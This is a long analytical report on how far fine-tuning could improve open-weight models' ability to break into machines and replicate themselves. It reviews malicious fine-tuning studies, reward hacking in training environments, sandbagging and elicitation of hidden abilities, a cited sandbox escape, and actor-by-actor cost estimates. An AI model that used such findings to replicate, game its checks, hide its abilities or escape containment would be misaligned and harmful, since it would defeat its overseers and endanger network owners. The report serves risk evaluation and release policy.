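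Skilled teams can considerably reduce how often agents game their checks. Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, repaired faulty checks during training. Across 20 experiments, gaming fell from 36.9% to 0.06%, and the share of unseen tasks that the agent solved within eight attempts rose from 21.7% to 46.7%. The *Gaia2* team stopped its agent's trick by adding one check. In the hardened environment that *The Verification Horizon* describes, attempts that tampered with the tests succeeded about 13 percentage points less often than attempts overall.

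Gaming therefore seems more likely to waste an actor's time and money than to make training impossible. But the actor has to notice the gaming to correct it, and the score can rise whether the agent is improving or cheating. An inexperienced trainer could easily end up with an agent that replicates badly despite its high score.

It could also behave badly in other ways. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* cites a study called *School of Reward Hacks*, which found that fine-tuning a model on examples of gaming can induce other kinds of misaligned behaviour. This would particularly concern someone planning to release an agent they cannot recall.

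### From a simulation to real networks

An agent that earns a high score without cheating has still earned it in a simulation. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, warns that synthetic environments tend to be simpler than reality and offer a limited range of situations, so agents can become too closely fitted to them. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (2026) uses a framework from robotics and control to describe how a simulation can differ from reality in what the agent observes, what actions it can take, how its surroundings change in response, and what earns a reward.

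Much of the measured evidence comes from systems unlike a replicating agent. *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2026) studied reinforcement learning, without language models, in systems of connected devices. An agent trained in simulation transferred poorly to the real system. *VagueBench* (2026) reports 270 real-world trials of embodied agents, which act in physical surroundings. Removing context from their instructions reduced their performance far more than it did in simulation, even though the real tasks were simpler. Research on simulated people is more relevant to whether an agent could earn money. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) cites a finding by Seshadri and colleagues that users simulated by language models are unreliable proxies for human users.

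Skills learned in simulation probably carry over to real systems more easily for software than the results from physical systems suggest. Part of the embodied agents' trouble came from imprecise movement, which has no close equivalent on a server. A virtual machine can run the same operating system and programs as a real one. Palisade's agent worked on rented machines as well as in containers, although no one had trained it in a simulation. Skill at installing a model would therefore probably carry over fairly well.

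Real environments respond differently, however, because they include people who want to stop the agent. An agent trained on an undefended network, like the Toronto team's, might learn to attack the same machine repeatedly, which could get it caught on a monitored network. Training could then make the agent better at replicating in the simulation but worse at replicating outside it.

AISI also found that some models noticed they were in a simulated environment and then refused to complete the task. Fine-tuning might remove the refusals, but it would not make the simulation more realistic.

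An actor could let the agent practise on real networks instead of simulated ones. But the agent would need many attempts, and most would fail at first, so defenders would have many chances to notice and study it before it became competent.

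## What fine-tuning for cyber offence has achieved

Several teams have trained open-weight models to break into machines more successfully, and their results are the closest published evidence on how far training would improve an agent's ability to replicate. Most teams measured the results with capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, security exercises in which an agent proves its success by finding a hidden piece of text.

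OpenAI trained a strong model with its best methods and found no clear improvement, while a university team trained a very small model for about $121 and more than doubled its success rate. Both results can be correct, because the teams started from very different models and used very different tests.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity, to try to find out what an attacker could turn it into. They call this procedure malicious fine-tuning and describe it in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). Developers of open-weight models had usually reported how often the released version refused harmful requests, which reveals little about what it could do after an attacker modified it.

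Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect suitable training data, and a large compute budget, for example seven figures in dollars. This attacker could not have trained a model like gpt-oss from scratch. To approximate the most sophisticated actors, the team used OpenAI's most effective reinforcement learning methods on gpt-oss-120b, the more capable of the two versions. They do not state how much they spent themselves.

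The model practised on 264 CTF challenges, which were at high-school level, university level or of unclassified difficulty. The team then tested it on professional-level challenges it had not practised on, and on five simulated networks where an agent has to chain several steps. The model could search the web, but the team blocked pages that contained solutions.

After the training, gpt-oss scored slightly higher on the professional challenges, but the difference was within the margin of error. On the simulated networks, it still scored 0% unless it received hints. OpenAI's closed model o3 also scored 0% without hints, so the networks were too hard to show which model was more capable. The trained gpt-oss remained below o3 overall. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High", the level in its safety framework at which it considers that a model significantly increases existing risks of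 severe harm.

The team also trained gpt-oss to imitate successful attempts by a stronger internal model and, separately, had it pick the best of several possible next steps. None of the alternatives they tried added more than four percentage points. They estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. Someone searching public code for flaws on their own computers might be able to make that many attempts, but doing so on somebody else's live system would probably attract attention.

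### Why the training added so little

The same team achieved much larger gains in biology, which they attribute mainly to the model no longer refusing and being able to use a web browser. Neither change helped in cybersecurity. The original gpt-oss had never refused the cyber tests. Even after the training, the model did not try to browse in 74% of its attempts, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4%.

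Most of the remaining failures came from mistakes that had little to do with security, such as misjudging how long commands would take, misusing tools, overlooking hints, and giving up on promising approaches too soon. Wallace and colleagues describe these as failures of general agentic skill, meaning the ability to carry out a long task with tools. They were not surprised that further training on security challenges made little difference, because gpt-oss had already been trained extensively in that skill.

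This diagnosis is plausible, but the team did not test it directly. They could have given the same security training to a model with less experience as an agent and checked whether it improved more. Other researchers have since run a similar test, and their results mostly support the diagnosis.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may have underestimated what an attacker could achieve. Their training data were limited and included no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. Their harness was simple, and other researchers had improved results with harnesses that track progress and delegate parts of the task. Some of their scores had margins of error several percentage points wide, so they could have missed a modest gain.

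The choice of test may have hidden a larger gain. The team did not report the trained model's scores on high-school and university challenges, because the model had been trained on them. The result therefore shows only whether practice on easier problems helps with harder ones. Fine-tuning might help an attacker considerably more if the targets resemble the training material.

OpenAI had an interest in a reassuring result, but it also had better training methods than almost any attacker, so its finding for gpt-oss deserves to be taken seriously. In the version of their paper presented at a machine-learning conference in 2026, Wallace and colleagues conclude that the net new harm from releasing the model is limited. This conclusion compares one model with what was already available in 2025. They had also warned that a series of releases could reach a dangerous level even if each added only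 a little.

### A 40% gain that came mostly from trying again

A study led from Princeton University seems to point the other way. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, report that an attacker could improve an agent's performance by more than 40% with eight hours on an H100 GPU, at a cost of less than $36. (The lead author is Boyi Wei, not the Wei who proposed the verifier's law.)

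The 40% gain is relative, and the problems were fairly easy. The unmodified agent, built on the open-weight model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, solved 58% of 36 high-school challenges in a single attempt, so a 40% improvement would bring it to about 81%.

The largest gain also came without fine-tuning. The model revised its own instructions after each failure and tried again, which leaves the weights unchanged. Much of the 40% gain may simply reflect the extra attempts, since the budget allowed up to 15 such rounds, whereas the 58% baseline is for one attempt. Two ordinary attempts would raise 58% to 82% if they were independent, although in practice an agent that fails a hard challenge once will probably fail it again. Revising the instructions did beat plain repetition, so the revisions also contributed.

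Wei and colleagues tested five methods of improving a model, including fine-tuning. They trained the model on 33 of its own successful attempts at cybersecurity challenges, and it then did consistently better than the original on new, similar ones. This took about seven GPU-hours. The gain was smaller than the one from revising the model's instructions, but notable given so few examples.

Longer training made the model's attempts less varied, so it solved fewer challenges when it had many tries, even though its success rate on a single try at the practice challenges rose. This could matter for a replicating agent, because a hundred copies that all approach a machine in the same way may all fail at the same point.

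Wei and colleagues distinguish between targets that an attacker can reset and targets on which failed attempts have lasting effects. An attacker can examine a program on their own computer as often as they like, but a live server may lock the account or block the connection after a few failures. Extra attempts are much less useful there, so the success rate of each attempt matters more. A worm falls between the two cases, because it can't keep retrying a well-monitored server without risking discovery, but it can move on to another server.

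### Larger gains from weaker starting points

*Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is a clearer test of fine-tuning because it compares single-attempt success rates before and after. The researchers, from Amazon and Monash University, trained Qwen3-32B on 486 successful attempts by two other open-weight models. They also list results from an earlier project, Cyber-Zero, which trained the same model on 9,464 synthetic examples.

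| Test | Qwen3-32B before training | After 486 examples | After 9,464 synthetic examples | DeepSeek-V3, without the training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-school challenges (91) | 65.9% | 83.5% | 82.4% | 82.5% |
| University challenges (192) | 4.7% | 10.4% | 13.5% | 6.2% |
| Professional challenges (40) | 5.0% | 17.5% | 17.5% | 27.5% |
| All challenges | 22.0% | 31.9% | 33.4% | 30.3% |

The training helped at every level. The gain at the professional level was equivalent to solving five more of the 40 challenges, so its exact size is uncertain, but OpenAI's null result evidently does not apply to every model. The trained model still failed almost nine in ten university challenges and more than eight in ten professional ones.

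DeepSeek-V3, one of the two models whose attempts served as training examples, is much larger than Qwen3-32B. The fine-tuned Qwen3-32B scored slightly higher than DeepSeek-V3 overall, but much lower on the professional challenges. An actor who had the hardware and cared only about difficult targets would therefore have done better to download DeepSeek-V3 than to fine-tune Qwen3-32B.

The largest improvement comes from *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (Normann, Happe and colleagues, 2026). The team, at the Vienna University of Technology, trained Qwen3 4B, a model small enough to run on an ordinary gaming computer, to escalate privileges on Linux. The agent starts with a limited user account and has to gain full administrator control. Intruders often need to do this after getting in, and a replicating agent might too.

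The researchers tested the model ten times on each of 12 scenarios, with a limit of 20 steps. The original model succeeded in 40.8% of runs. Training it on a larger open-weight model's successful attempts raised this to 79.2%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 93.3%. The researchers estimate that training the final model cost about $121. This excludes their own time and the other versions they trained to find a good method, so someone starting without their knowledge would probably spend considerably more.

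The new skill was narrow. The model succeeded in every run of the ten scenarios that involved types of weakness it had practised on, though the details differed. It also succeeded in every run of an eleventh scenario, which the untrained model could already solve. The remaining scenario involved a type of weakness that the researchers had deliberately left out of the training, and the model succeeded in only two of ten runs.

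Larger models often matched or beat the trained model without fine-tuning. Gemma 4 31B succeeded in 80.8% of all runs, including all ten runs of the scenario that the trained model failed. The open-weight DeepSeek V4 Flash, which supplied the training examples, reached 99.2%, leaving almost no room for fine-tuning to improve on it in this test. The closed model Claude Opus 4.7 reached 100%. But the older DeepSeek V3.2 managed only 52.5% within the step limit, so size alone did not guarantee a high score.

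### Why the results differ

Differences in prior training as agents probably explain much of the disagreement. Before the training, Qwen3 4B's success rate in a separate check fell from 42.1% with detailed instructions to 21.7% with minimal ones. After the training, it stayed between 88.3% and 91.7% however the instructions were worded. Part of the improvement therefore came from learning to work reliably as an agent. OpenAI had already given gpt-oss extensive training of this kind, so Wallace and colleagues could not obtain the same gain again.

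Results also depended on how closely the test resembled the training. The Vienna model excelled at the types of weakness it had been trained on and did badly at the one it had not. Wei and colleagues took their training and test challenges from the same high-school competition. OpenAI set gpt-oss a harder task by training it on easier challenges and testing it on professional ones.

Test difficulty alone does not explain the disagreement, because Qwen3-32B also improved on professional challenges. But a test can miss a real improvement if the model almost always succeeds or never does. On the simulated networks, gpt-oss never succeeded, and a version that completed four steps of a five-step attack would have scored the same as one that completed none.

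A shortage of practice material is a less convincing explanation. OpenAI used 264 challenges, and the 486 examples that improved Qwen3-32B came from a similar number, 274, although the two sets may have differed in quality. OpenAI's methods were also probably no worse than the university teams'. Imitation helped the Qwen models but not gpt-oss, which suggests that the starting model made the difference.

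In these studies, training fairly consistently helps most when the starting model is small or has little prior training as an agent, and when the test closely resembles the training tasks. The explanations cannot be separated completely, because each team changed several things at once. It is also unclear whether training taught the models new skills or [brought out abilities they already had].

### What would carry over to replication

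Better break-in skills would help an agent to replicate only to the extent that failed break-ins are what prevents it from replicating. In Palisade's tests, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B gained control of the target in 30 of 47 runs and produced a working copy in 9 (19%). By a rough calculation, training that made every break-in succeed would have raised this replication rate to about 30% if the later stages had gone as before, while training that instead perfected everything after the break-in would have raised it to about 64%. For Qwen3.6-27B, either improvement would have raised the rate from 33% to a little under 60%.

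The Palisade targets were easy to break into, so the calculation understates how much security training would help against better-protected machines. It still suggests that an actor who trained an agent only on security challenges would neglect a large part of the problem.

Many of the Palisade agents' failures after the break-in, such as transfers that timed out, resemble those that OpenAI observed. OpenAI's training did not remove these problems, which might suggest that training would not remove them from replication either.

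But installing a copy of a model is much more repetitive than solving professional CTF challenges, each of which is a new puzzle. An agent that replicates installs the same files and software each time, on machines that differ in limited ways. This is closer to the Vienna experiment, where a model trained only by imitation sometimes ran out of steps before finishing a familiar task, and reinforcement learning largely corrected the problem. Training could probably make a small model much more reliable at installation too, although none of these studies tried it.

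Breaking into varied machines is harder to learn this way. The Vienna model struggled with an unfamiliar type of weakness, which would be a serious handicap on real networks, where the agent's maker can't foresee everything it will meet. An agent that is reliable only against the weaknesses it practised on also loses some of its advantage over an older worm such as WannaCry. A large general model would be more adaptable, but it could run on fewer machines.

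This trade-off may make fine-tuning more valuable for replication than for most other kinds of cyber offence. A criminal who runs an agent on a rented server can use the largest model available, but an agent that carries its own weights needs a model that its hosts can run. The trained Vienna model takes up 8 gigabytes, compared with about 160 for DeepSeek V4 Flash. If training can bring a small model close to a large one on the few tasks that replication requires, it can greatly increase the number of possible hosts, even if the small model performs no better than the best model an actor could otherwise use.

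The Vienna test was far from a real intrusion. The agent began with access to a single machine, every scenario contained a weakness, and nobody was defending the machine. For a real intrusion, the model would also have to learn several such skills and combine them. OpenAI tested whether models could combine skills in simulated networks, and no model completed one without hints.

Removing refusals may be an easier way to improve the performance of a model that refuses as often as Qwen3.5-122B-A10B did in the Palisade tests. Wallace and colleagues brought gpt-oss's refusal rate on unsafe requests close to zero while preserving its general ability.

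### Whether the null result holds for newer models

OpenAI found that gpt-oss remained less capable than o3 even after malicious fine-tuning, but this provides little reassurance about the models of 2026. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 is similar to Claude Opus 4.6 in cyber capability, which suggests that anyone can now download a model well beyond o3's level.

The other claim is that fine-tuning adds little to a model with extensive agent training. This might be even truer now, because some developers include offensive security in their ordinary training. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report from the electronics company Xiaomi, describes training two open-weight models with reinforcement learning on coding, general, visual and cybersecurity tasks. The cybersecurity tasks required the models to reproduce known flaws in real software. Xiaomi reports that both models' scores on its own cybersecurity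 benchmark rose steadily during training.

Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on this stage for the larger model and $0.9 million for the smaller one, covering all subjects. That is roughly the budget OpenAI imagined for its attacker, and anyone who downloads the models gets the benefit of this training for free. A malicious actor who then trained them on similar tasks would be repeating Xiaomi's work and might gain little.

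There are also two reasons to expect fine-tuning to add more to newer models than it did to gpt-oss in 2025. If general agentic failures held gpt-oss back, a newer model with fewer such failures might benefit from specialised security training that gpt-oss could not use. Reinforcement learning also requires a model to succeed at a task occasionally, and newer models may do so on long tasks where gpt-oss always failed.

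The Xiaomi models provide some evidence that reinforcement learning still improves strong agents. On DeepSWE, a test of programming skill, the larger model rose from 58.4% to 72.6% with this training and the smaller one from 48.7% to 65.7%. But these models had not yet been through their main reinforcement learning, whereas gpt-oss had. The gains show what a developer can achieve in that stage, and the finished model that a malicious actor starts from may already include most of them.

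To help other researchers, the company also released training environments, its training software and a smaller model with 9 billion parameters. In its experiments, reinforcement learning further improved this small model on a range of tasks. The release reduces the engineering work that OpenAI assumed only a sophisticated attacker could manage. It may let more people train an agent, even if it does not raise the highest capability anyone can reach.

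For the largest open-weight models of 2026, specialised training will probably add only modestly to general break-in skill, because their developers have already trained them in much of it. There is much less reason to expect a small gain for small models and narrow, repetitive tasks, which matter most for an agent that has to copy its own weights to other machines. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats testing under adversarial fine-tuning as necessary before any open-weight release. For replication, these tests should cover a developer's smallest capable models as well as its flagship, and include installation as well as break-ins.

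## What evaluators learn from fine-tuning models to reveal their abilities

Developers who fine-tune their own model before release want to find out what it could do in somebody else's hands. A model may have abilities that it doesn't show when asked to perform a task. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2022 finding by Perez and colleagues that some models gave worse answers to users who described themselves as uneducated. Evaluators use the term "elicitation" for the effort to bring out the most that a model can do, and fine-tuning is one way to do it.

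Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model exhibits an ability if it performs a task well when asked, and possesses it if some reasonable prompt would get it to perform well. A reasonable prompt could ask the model to translate like a professional, but it could not include a French–English dictionary, because that would supply the ability. Fine-tuning can either draw out an ability the model already possesses or supply a new one, and evaluators cannot tell from the score afterwards which has happened.

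### Why a higher score can mislead

A model may score higher after fine-tuning because it no longer refuses, because it now uses a skill it already had, or because it has learned something new. The cause matters little to an actor who wants a working agent, but it matters to anyone estimating how many actors could produce one, since bringing out an existing skill often takes very little training, while teaching a new one may take a lot of data and expertise.

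Evaluators can separate out refusals fairly easily if they record them. In Palisade's tests, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B made 9 working copies in 124 runs, all of them in the 47 runs it did not refuse. In a hypothetical comparison, a version fine-tuned for replication never refuses and succeeds in 30 of 124 runs.

| Version of the model | Successes in 124 runs | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original, counting refusals as failures | 9 | 7% |
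| Original, if it had never refused (projection) | about 24 | 19% |
| Fine-tuned (invented for this example) | 30 | 24% |

An evaluator who counted refusals as failures would report that the training had more than tripled the success rate. But if the original model had never refused, and had succeeded at the same rate as in the runs it did attempt, it would have succeeded about 24 times. Compliance would then account for about 15 of the 21 extra successes, and greater skill for the other 6. Even those 6 could be luck, because 47 runs are too few to distinguish a success rate of 19% from one of 24%.

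The projection could also be too generous, since training a model to comply can damage it. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) trained several models to stop refusing harmful requests. Refusals fell almost to zero, but performance on most other tasks got worse. OpenAI avoided such damage with gpt-oss. The safest comparison is with a version of the same model that evaluators have trained only to comply.

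It is hard to tell whether fine-tuning revealed an existing skill or taught a new one. The amount of training gives some indication, since a handful of examples can hardly teach a complicated skill from nothing. So does the source of the examples. Boyi Wei and colleagues trained their model on its own successful attempts, so the training probably made it more reliable at things it could already do. The Vienna team's model learned from a larger model's attempts and did badly on the one type of weakness it hadn't practised, which looks more like new learning.

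A rise in score after fine-tuning can also reflect both hidden ability and other improvements. Taylor and colleagues studied a model that deliberately scored 13 percentage points below its ability on a set of capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges. Fine-tuning it on one demonstration raised its score by about 35 points, so more than 20 of those points came from something other than the hidden ability, such as new learning or skills the model had not been using well. The researchers also kept the version from whichever stage of training scored best, which probably inflated the gain.

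On tic-tac-toe, one demonstration brought most of the models tested close to a perfect score. The opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by repeating the moves it had seen. An agent could likewise pass a replication test by repeating the steps it had seen if evaluators trained and tested it on identical machines.

### How little training recovers a hidden skill

Researchers can judge how well a method elicits a model's abilities only if they know what those abilities are. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore trained models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the full performance without the password.

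On tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving mathematics problems, training on a single good demonstration often recovered most of a model's hidden ability. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because each answer contains so little information. Training on one locked subject usually unlocked others, even when each had its own password.

The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When the demonstrations came from a weaker model that often made mistakes, the locked models ended up better than that model but well below their own full ability, however many demonstrations they were trained on. This is a problem for evaluators of the most capable models, who may only have demonstrations from an older model.

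In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues tested elicitation techniques on models with hidden abilities, including some they had made by a different method, called circuit-breaking. Taylor and colleagues cite the paper as further evidence that fine-tuning on a few examples works. They also cite its finding that training a model not to refuse can recover performance hidden behind a password, but they could not reproduce this result. They suggest that earlier researchers succeeded partly because their training examples were closer to the test.

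Passwords are an artificial way to hide an ability. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, studied a case closer to what a developer might do before an open-weight release. They applied eight "unlearning" methods, meant to remove biology knowledge with dangerous uses, to a model with 8 billion parameters. The original model answered 70% of the test questions correctly, and after unlearning it did little better than guessing.

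Fine-tuning on at most 128 examples restored more than 30 percentage points of performance for every knowledge-removal method that had left the model otherwise useful. The knowledge had probably remained in the weights, since so few examples could hardly have retaught the whole subject. One method designed to resist tampering mostly held up, but the model it produced often struggled to write fluently.

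Che and colleagues also compared fine-tuning with attacks that only change the prompt. On 64 of 65 versions of the model, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning recovered at least as much ability as the best of five prompting attacks. A developer who tests an open-weight model only by prompting it will therefore tend to underestimate what it can do after fine-tuning.

These results suggest that if an open-weight model can already install and run a copy of itself but rarely does so, a malicious actor might need very few fine-tuning examples to make it do so reliably. The evidence is indirect, because most of it concerns questions, short programs and single problems, whereas a replicating agent has to complete a long series of steps on a machine that responds to its actions.

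### Where recovery failed

Some attempts to elicit an ability recovered little or nothing, even though the researchers knew the model had it. Greenblatt and colleagues tried reinforcement learning for cases where nobody can supply good demonstrations but a program can check the answers. It recovered most of the hidden performance in programming. In mathematics, however, the locked model was imitating a model so weak that it almost never found a correct solution, so the training had little to reinforce.

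Fine-tuning can also fail to reveal a hidden ability if it uses the wrong task. Taylor and colleagues gave a team of auditors five models, two of which were hiding abilities. One hid them across many tasks, and training it on one example from a science test raised its score on CTF challenges by 17 points. The other underperformed only on the CTF challenges. Training it on other subjects did not raise its CTF score, and the auditors wrongly cleared it. They had 80 working hours for this stage and ran out of time before they could set up training on tasks that involve tools.

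The researchers had deliberately made this model deceptive, and nothing suggests that current open-weight models hide an ability to replicate. But time pressure could affect any evaluator. Evaluators in a hurry are likely to leave out agent tasks, which matter most for replication, because they take longer to set up and run than written questions.

Fine-tuning isn't always the best method either. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) studied the same kinds of model as *The Elicitation Game*. The table shows the accuracy they recovered from versions built on the same base model.

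| How the model's ability was hidden | Five worked examples in the prompt | Ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Password | 58% | 28% |
| Circuit-breaking | 27% | 58% |

An evaluator who tried only one of these methods would have badly underestimated one of the two models. Fine-tuning worked poorly on the password-locked model, which seems to conflict with the earlier finding that one demonstration is often enough. The most likely explanation is that the benchmarks were multiple choice, a format for which Greenblatt and colleagues had also needed many more examples.

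Chance also affects the outcome. In another experiment, Niyigaba and colleagues prompted Qwen3-32B to underperform and then fine-tuned it in five separate runs. It averaged 77% on a reasoning test, with a reported spread of 32 points either way. A team that did only one run might have concluded that the method did not work.

### What success and failure establish

If evaluators fine-tune a model and it then performs a dangerous task, they have shown that the resources they used are enough to bring out the ability. Those resources are an upper limit on what is needed, because someone else may find a method that requires fewer. They may still understate the difficulty for a typical criminal, who lacks the evaluators' expertise and may not have their data. The result also shows only that the model can perform the task under the conditions of the test.

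If fine-tuning fails to reveal an ability, the ability may be absent, or the method, the examples or the amount of training may have been wrong. Small samples add to the doubt. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B never produced a working copy in the 25 Palisade runs where it did not refuse, but a model that succeeded 11% of the time would still fail 25 times in a row about 1 time in 20. That success rate could be plenty for an agent that can try many machines.

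Some failures to reveal an ability, such as OpenAI's null result for gpt-oss, deserve more weight than others. Evaluators can check a method on a model in which they have hidden a known skill. If the method recovers that skill but finds nothing in the model under test, the failure is stronger evidence that the model lacks the ability. This check is probably somewhat too easy because, as Taylor and colleagues warn, abilities locked with a password may be easier to recover than ones a model conceals for other reasons. The check also doesn't cover skills the model would have to learn from scratch.

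A failure to reveal an ability also becomes weaker evidence over time, because anyone can return to an open-weight model later with better methods. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, and that protections can at best make this sufficiently laborious. Evaluators should therefore report a failure together with the effort behind it, such as "not found with this much training and these methods", instead of concluding that the model lacks the ability.

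### The experiment that is missing

Nobody appears to have published a direct test of how much fine-tuning improves a model's ability to replicate. None of the teams that demonstrated replication, including Air and colleagues, fine-tuned a model for it. No preprint since March 2026 seems to report such a test, although a developer or government institute may have run one and described it elsewhere or kept it private.

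The available evidence therefore comes from related subjects. The cyber studies measure how training improves a model's ability to break into systems, and the elicitation studies measure how easily training recovers knowledge and skills for short tasks. Neither group covers installation, the stage where many of the Palisade agents failed.

Even the evidence on unmodified models is open to dispute. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) rated the evidence for autonomous replication as "speculative" because, of the two studies they assessed, the Fudan study supported it and *RepliBench* pointed against it. The rating covers only systems available up to mid-2025, so it leaves out the Palisade and Toronto experiments, which considerably strengthen the case for the basic capability but do not show what training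 would add.

Developers' safety policies also give them less reason to run the test than before. According to Air and colleagues, OpenAI has moved self-replication to a research category in its safety framework, and capabilities in that category do not delay releases. Anthropic has dropped self-replication from the list of capabilities that trigger its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards.

### Whether to run it and what to publish

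Developers have the strongest reason to run the test before release, while they can still withhold the weights. Casper and colleagues report that gpt-oss-120b had more than 3 million downloads a month, so a developer who discovered a dangerous ability after release would be too late to keep the model from potential attackers. If fine-tuning improved models only slightly, defenders could concentrate on what unmodified models can do. But tests of the released version would seriously understate the risk if fine-tuning made small models much more capable.

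Uuk and colleagues note that for the most dangerous capabilities, responsible researchers may never be able to run very realistic tests. For example, nobody should release a self-replicating agent on the internet to test how far it spreads. But comparing a model before and after fine-tuning requires less realism than predicting whether an agent would survive outside the test environment. Both versions can be tested on the same isolated machines, including types that neither has practised on, and the difference between their scores would be informative even if both scores were too high. That difference might not carry over to well-defended targets, though.

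The main danger of the experiment is that it creates the kind of agent it is meant to assess. Someone could steal the trained weights, or the agent could escape. Air and colleagues cite an incident in which Anthropic's Mythos model escaped from a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it. A small open-weight model is much less capable, but the experiment would have trained this one in the skills that make an escape hard to reverse. Only organisations that can isolate the machines completely and destroy the weights afterwards should attempt the experiment.

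Evaluators must also decide how much to publish. Casper and colleagues argue that a rigorous science of open-weight safety depends on openness about methods and evaluations, and outsiders can't properly check a result without knowing how the researchers obtained it. Palisade published its full experimental set-up, while the Toronto team withheld important parts of theirs. A model trained to replicate calls for more caution than either team exercised, because anyone who obtained the weights could use the model without having to train it themselves. The training environment would be almost as useful to an attacker, who could use it to train newer models.

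Evaluators can share a result without sharing the method. The British AI Security Institute tested the models in Che and colleagues' study with attacks that it did not disclose to the rest of the team, and the study still reports how well they worked. For replication, evaluators could publish the size of the gain from fine-tuning, the refusal counts and a rough cost, and let a few other trusted teams examine the details. News of a large gain might encourage some attackers to try, but the general techniques are already public, and people deciding whether to release a model need to know about the gain more than attackers do.

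## What such an effort would cost and what it would gain

Nobody appears to have published what it costs to train a model to replicate, but cybersecurity experiments and the market for training environments allow a rough estimate. An individual might spend $1,000–20,000 and several months of spare time, a criminal group $200,000–2 million, and a state-backed team $3–20 million. The individual could hope to make a small model reliable at a few familiar steps, while the state-backed team could aim for a model that can handle varied, defended machines.

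Any of these actors could instead wait for a better open-weight model, which would be free. Training is therefore worth paying for only if it gives the actor something that a free release will not provide soon.

### A rough estimate for each actor

These ranges cover the work up to launch.

| | Individual | Criminal group | State-backed team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing for the successful training run | $100–2,000 | $5,000–100,000 | $500,000–3 million |
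| Building and checking environments | Own time | $50,000–500,000 | $500,000–5 million |
| Skilled labour | 3–12 months, unpaid | $150,000–1 million | $1–5 million |
| Failed attempts | $500–20,000 | $15,000–500,000 | $1–9 million |
| Total | About $1,000–20,000, plus own time | About $200,000–2 million | About $3–20 million |

Each total could easily be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. The labour figures assume that a specialist costs $150,000–250,000 a year, which is a guess at ordinary salaries. A criminal group might have to pay more to attract people willing to take the risk. A state that already employs specialists and owns suitable computers would need much less new money than the table shows.

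### Computing

The Vienna team's training run cost about $121, and Xiaomi's larger training run cost about 20,000 times as much. Wei and colleagues limited their attacker to less than $36, while Wallace and colleagues imagined one who could spend millions.

The cheap runs used fairly small models and short tasks. Replication takes longer, and reinforcement learning needs many attempts at it. In Palisade's unattended chain, each hop took about 54 minutes, mostly on hardware that rents for $1–2 an hour. The mathematics project made 8,192 attempts at every training step. At that rental price, the same number of replication attempts would cost about $7,000–15,000, and a hundred such steps would cost $0.7–1.5 million. An actor could reduce this by making fewer attempts or running several on one processor, but the estimate leaves out the second machine that each attempt needs to copy to.

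An industry estimate gives a similar total. Mechanize, a company that builds training environments, estimates that reinforcement learning uses about $2,400 of computing per task, according to Barber and Denain in a newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI. At that rate, training on OpenAI's 264 security challenges would cost about $630,000.

Imitation is much cheaper because a stronger model can supply the examples. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that cybersecurity tasks the models solved every time cost about $6 each for GLM-5.2 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. At those prices, the 486 successful attempts that improved Qwen3-32B would cost roughly $140–3,000. Harder tasks would cost more because failed attempts also have to be paid for.

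Few projects with published costs fall between these extremes, so the computing range for a criminal group is the least certain of the three.

### Environments and their checks

Barber and Denain's interviewees say that AI companies usually pay $200–2,000 for a training task and its automatic check. An especially complex software task can cost $20,000, but that is rare. The simulated software in which the agent works may cost extra. SemiAnalysis, a firm that researches the chip and AI industries, reports that a replica of a website often costs about $20,000 and that OpenAI has bought hundreds of them. One interviewee cited a price of about $300,000 for a good replica of a product as complex as the messaging service Slack.

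The estimate for a criminal group assumes about 250 tasks, close to the number of challenges OpenAI and the CTF-Dojo team used, at $200–2,000 each. The estimate for a state-backed team assumes the same number at $2,000–20,000 each, because varied, defended networks are complicated to build. An individual would have to rely mostly on published exercises, which are free but cover break-ins much better than installation.

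Secrecy may raise the cost of building environments. Barber and Denain report that a task costs four to five times as much if the supplier can sell it to only one customer. A malicious actor who builds environments in secret would likewise have nobody to share the cost with.

Public evaluations of replication also give some indication of the effort required. A set of 86 tasks, the size of *RepliBench*, would cost about $17,000–170,000 at the usual commercial prices, or $1.7 million if every task were as complex as the most expensive ones. The Palisade paper has six authors, who tested agents on four vulnerable web applications, tried 22 versions of the instructions and carried out more than 1,000 runs. If each author spent between one and six months on this work, which did not include training a model, it took between half a person-year and three person-years.

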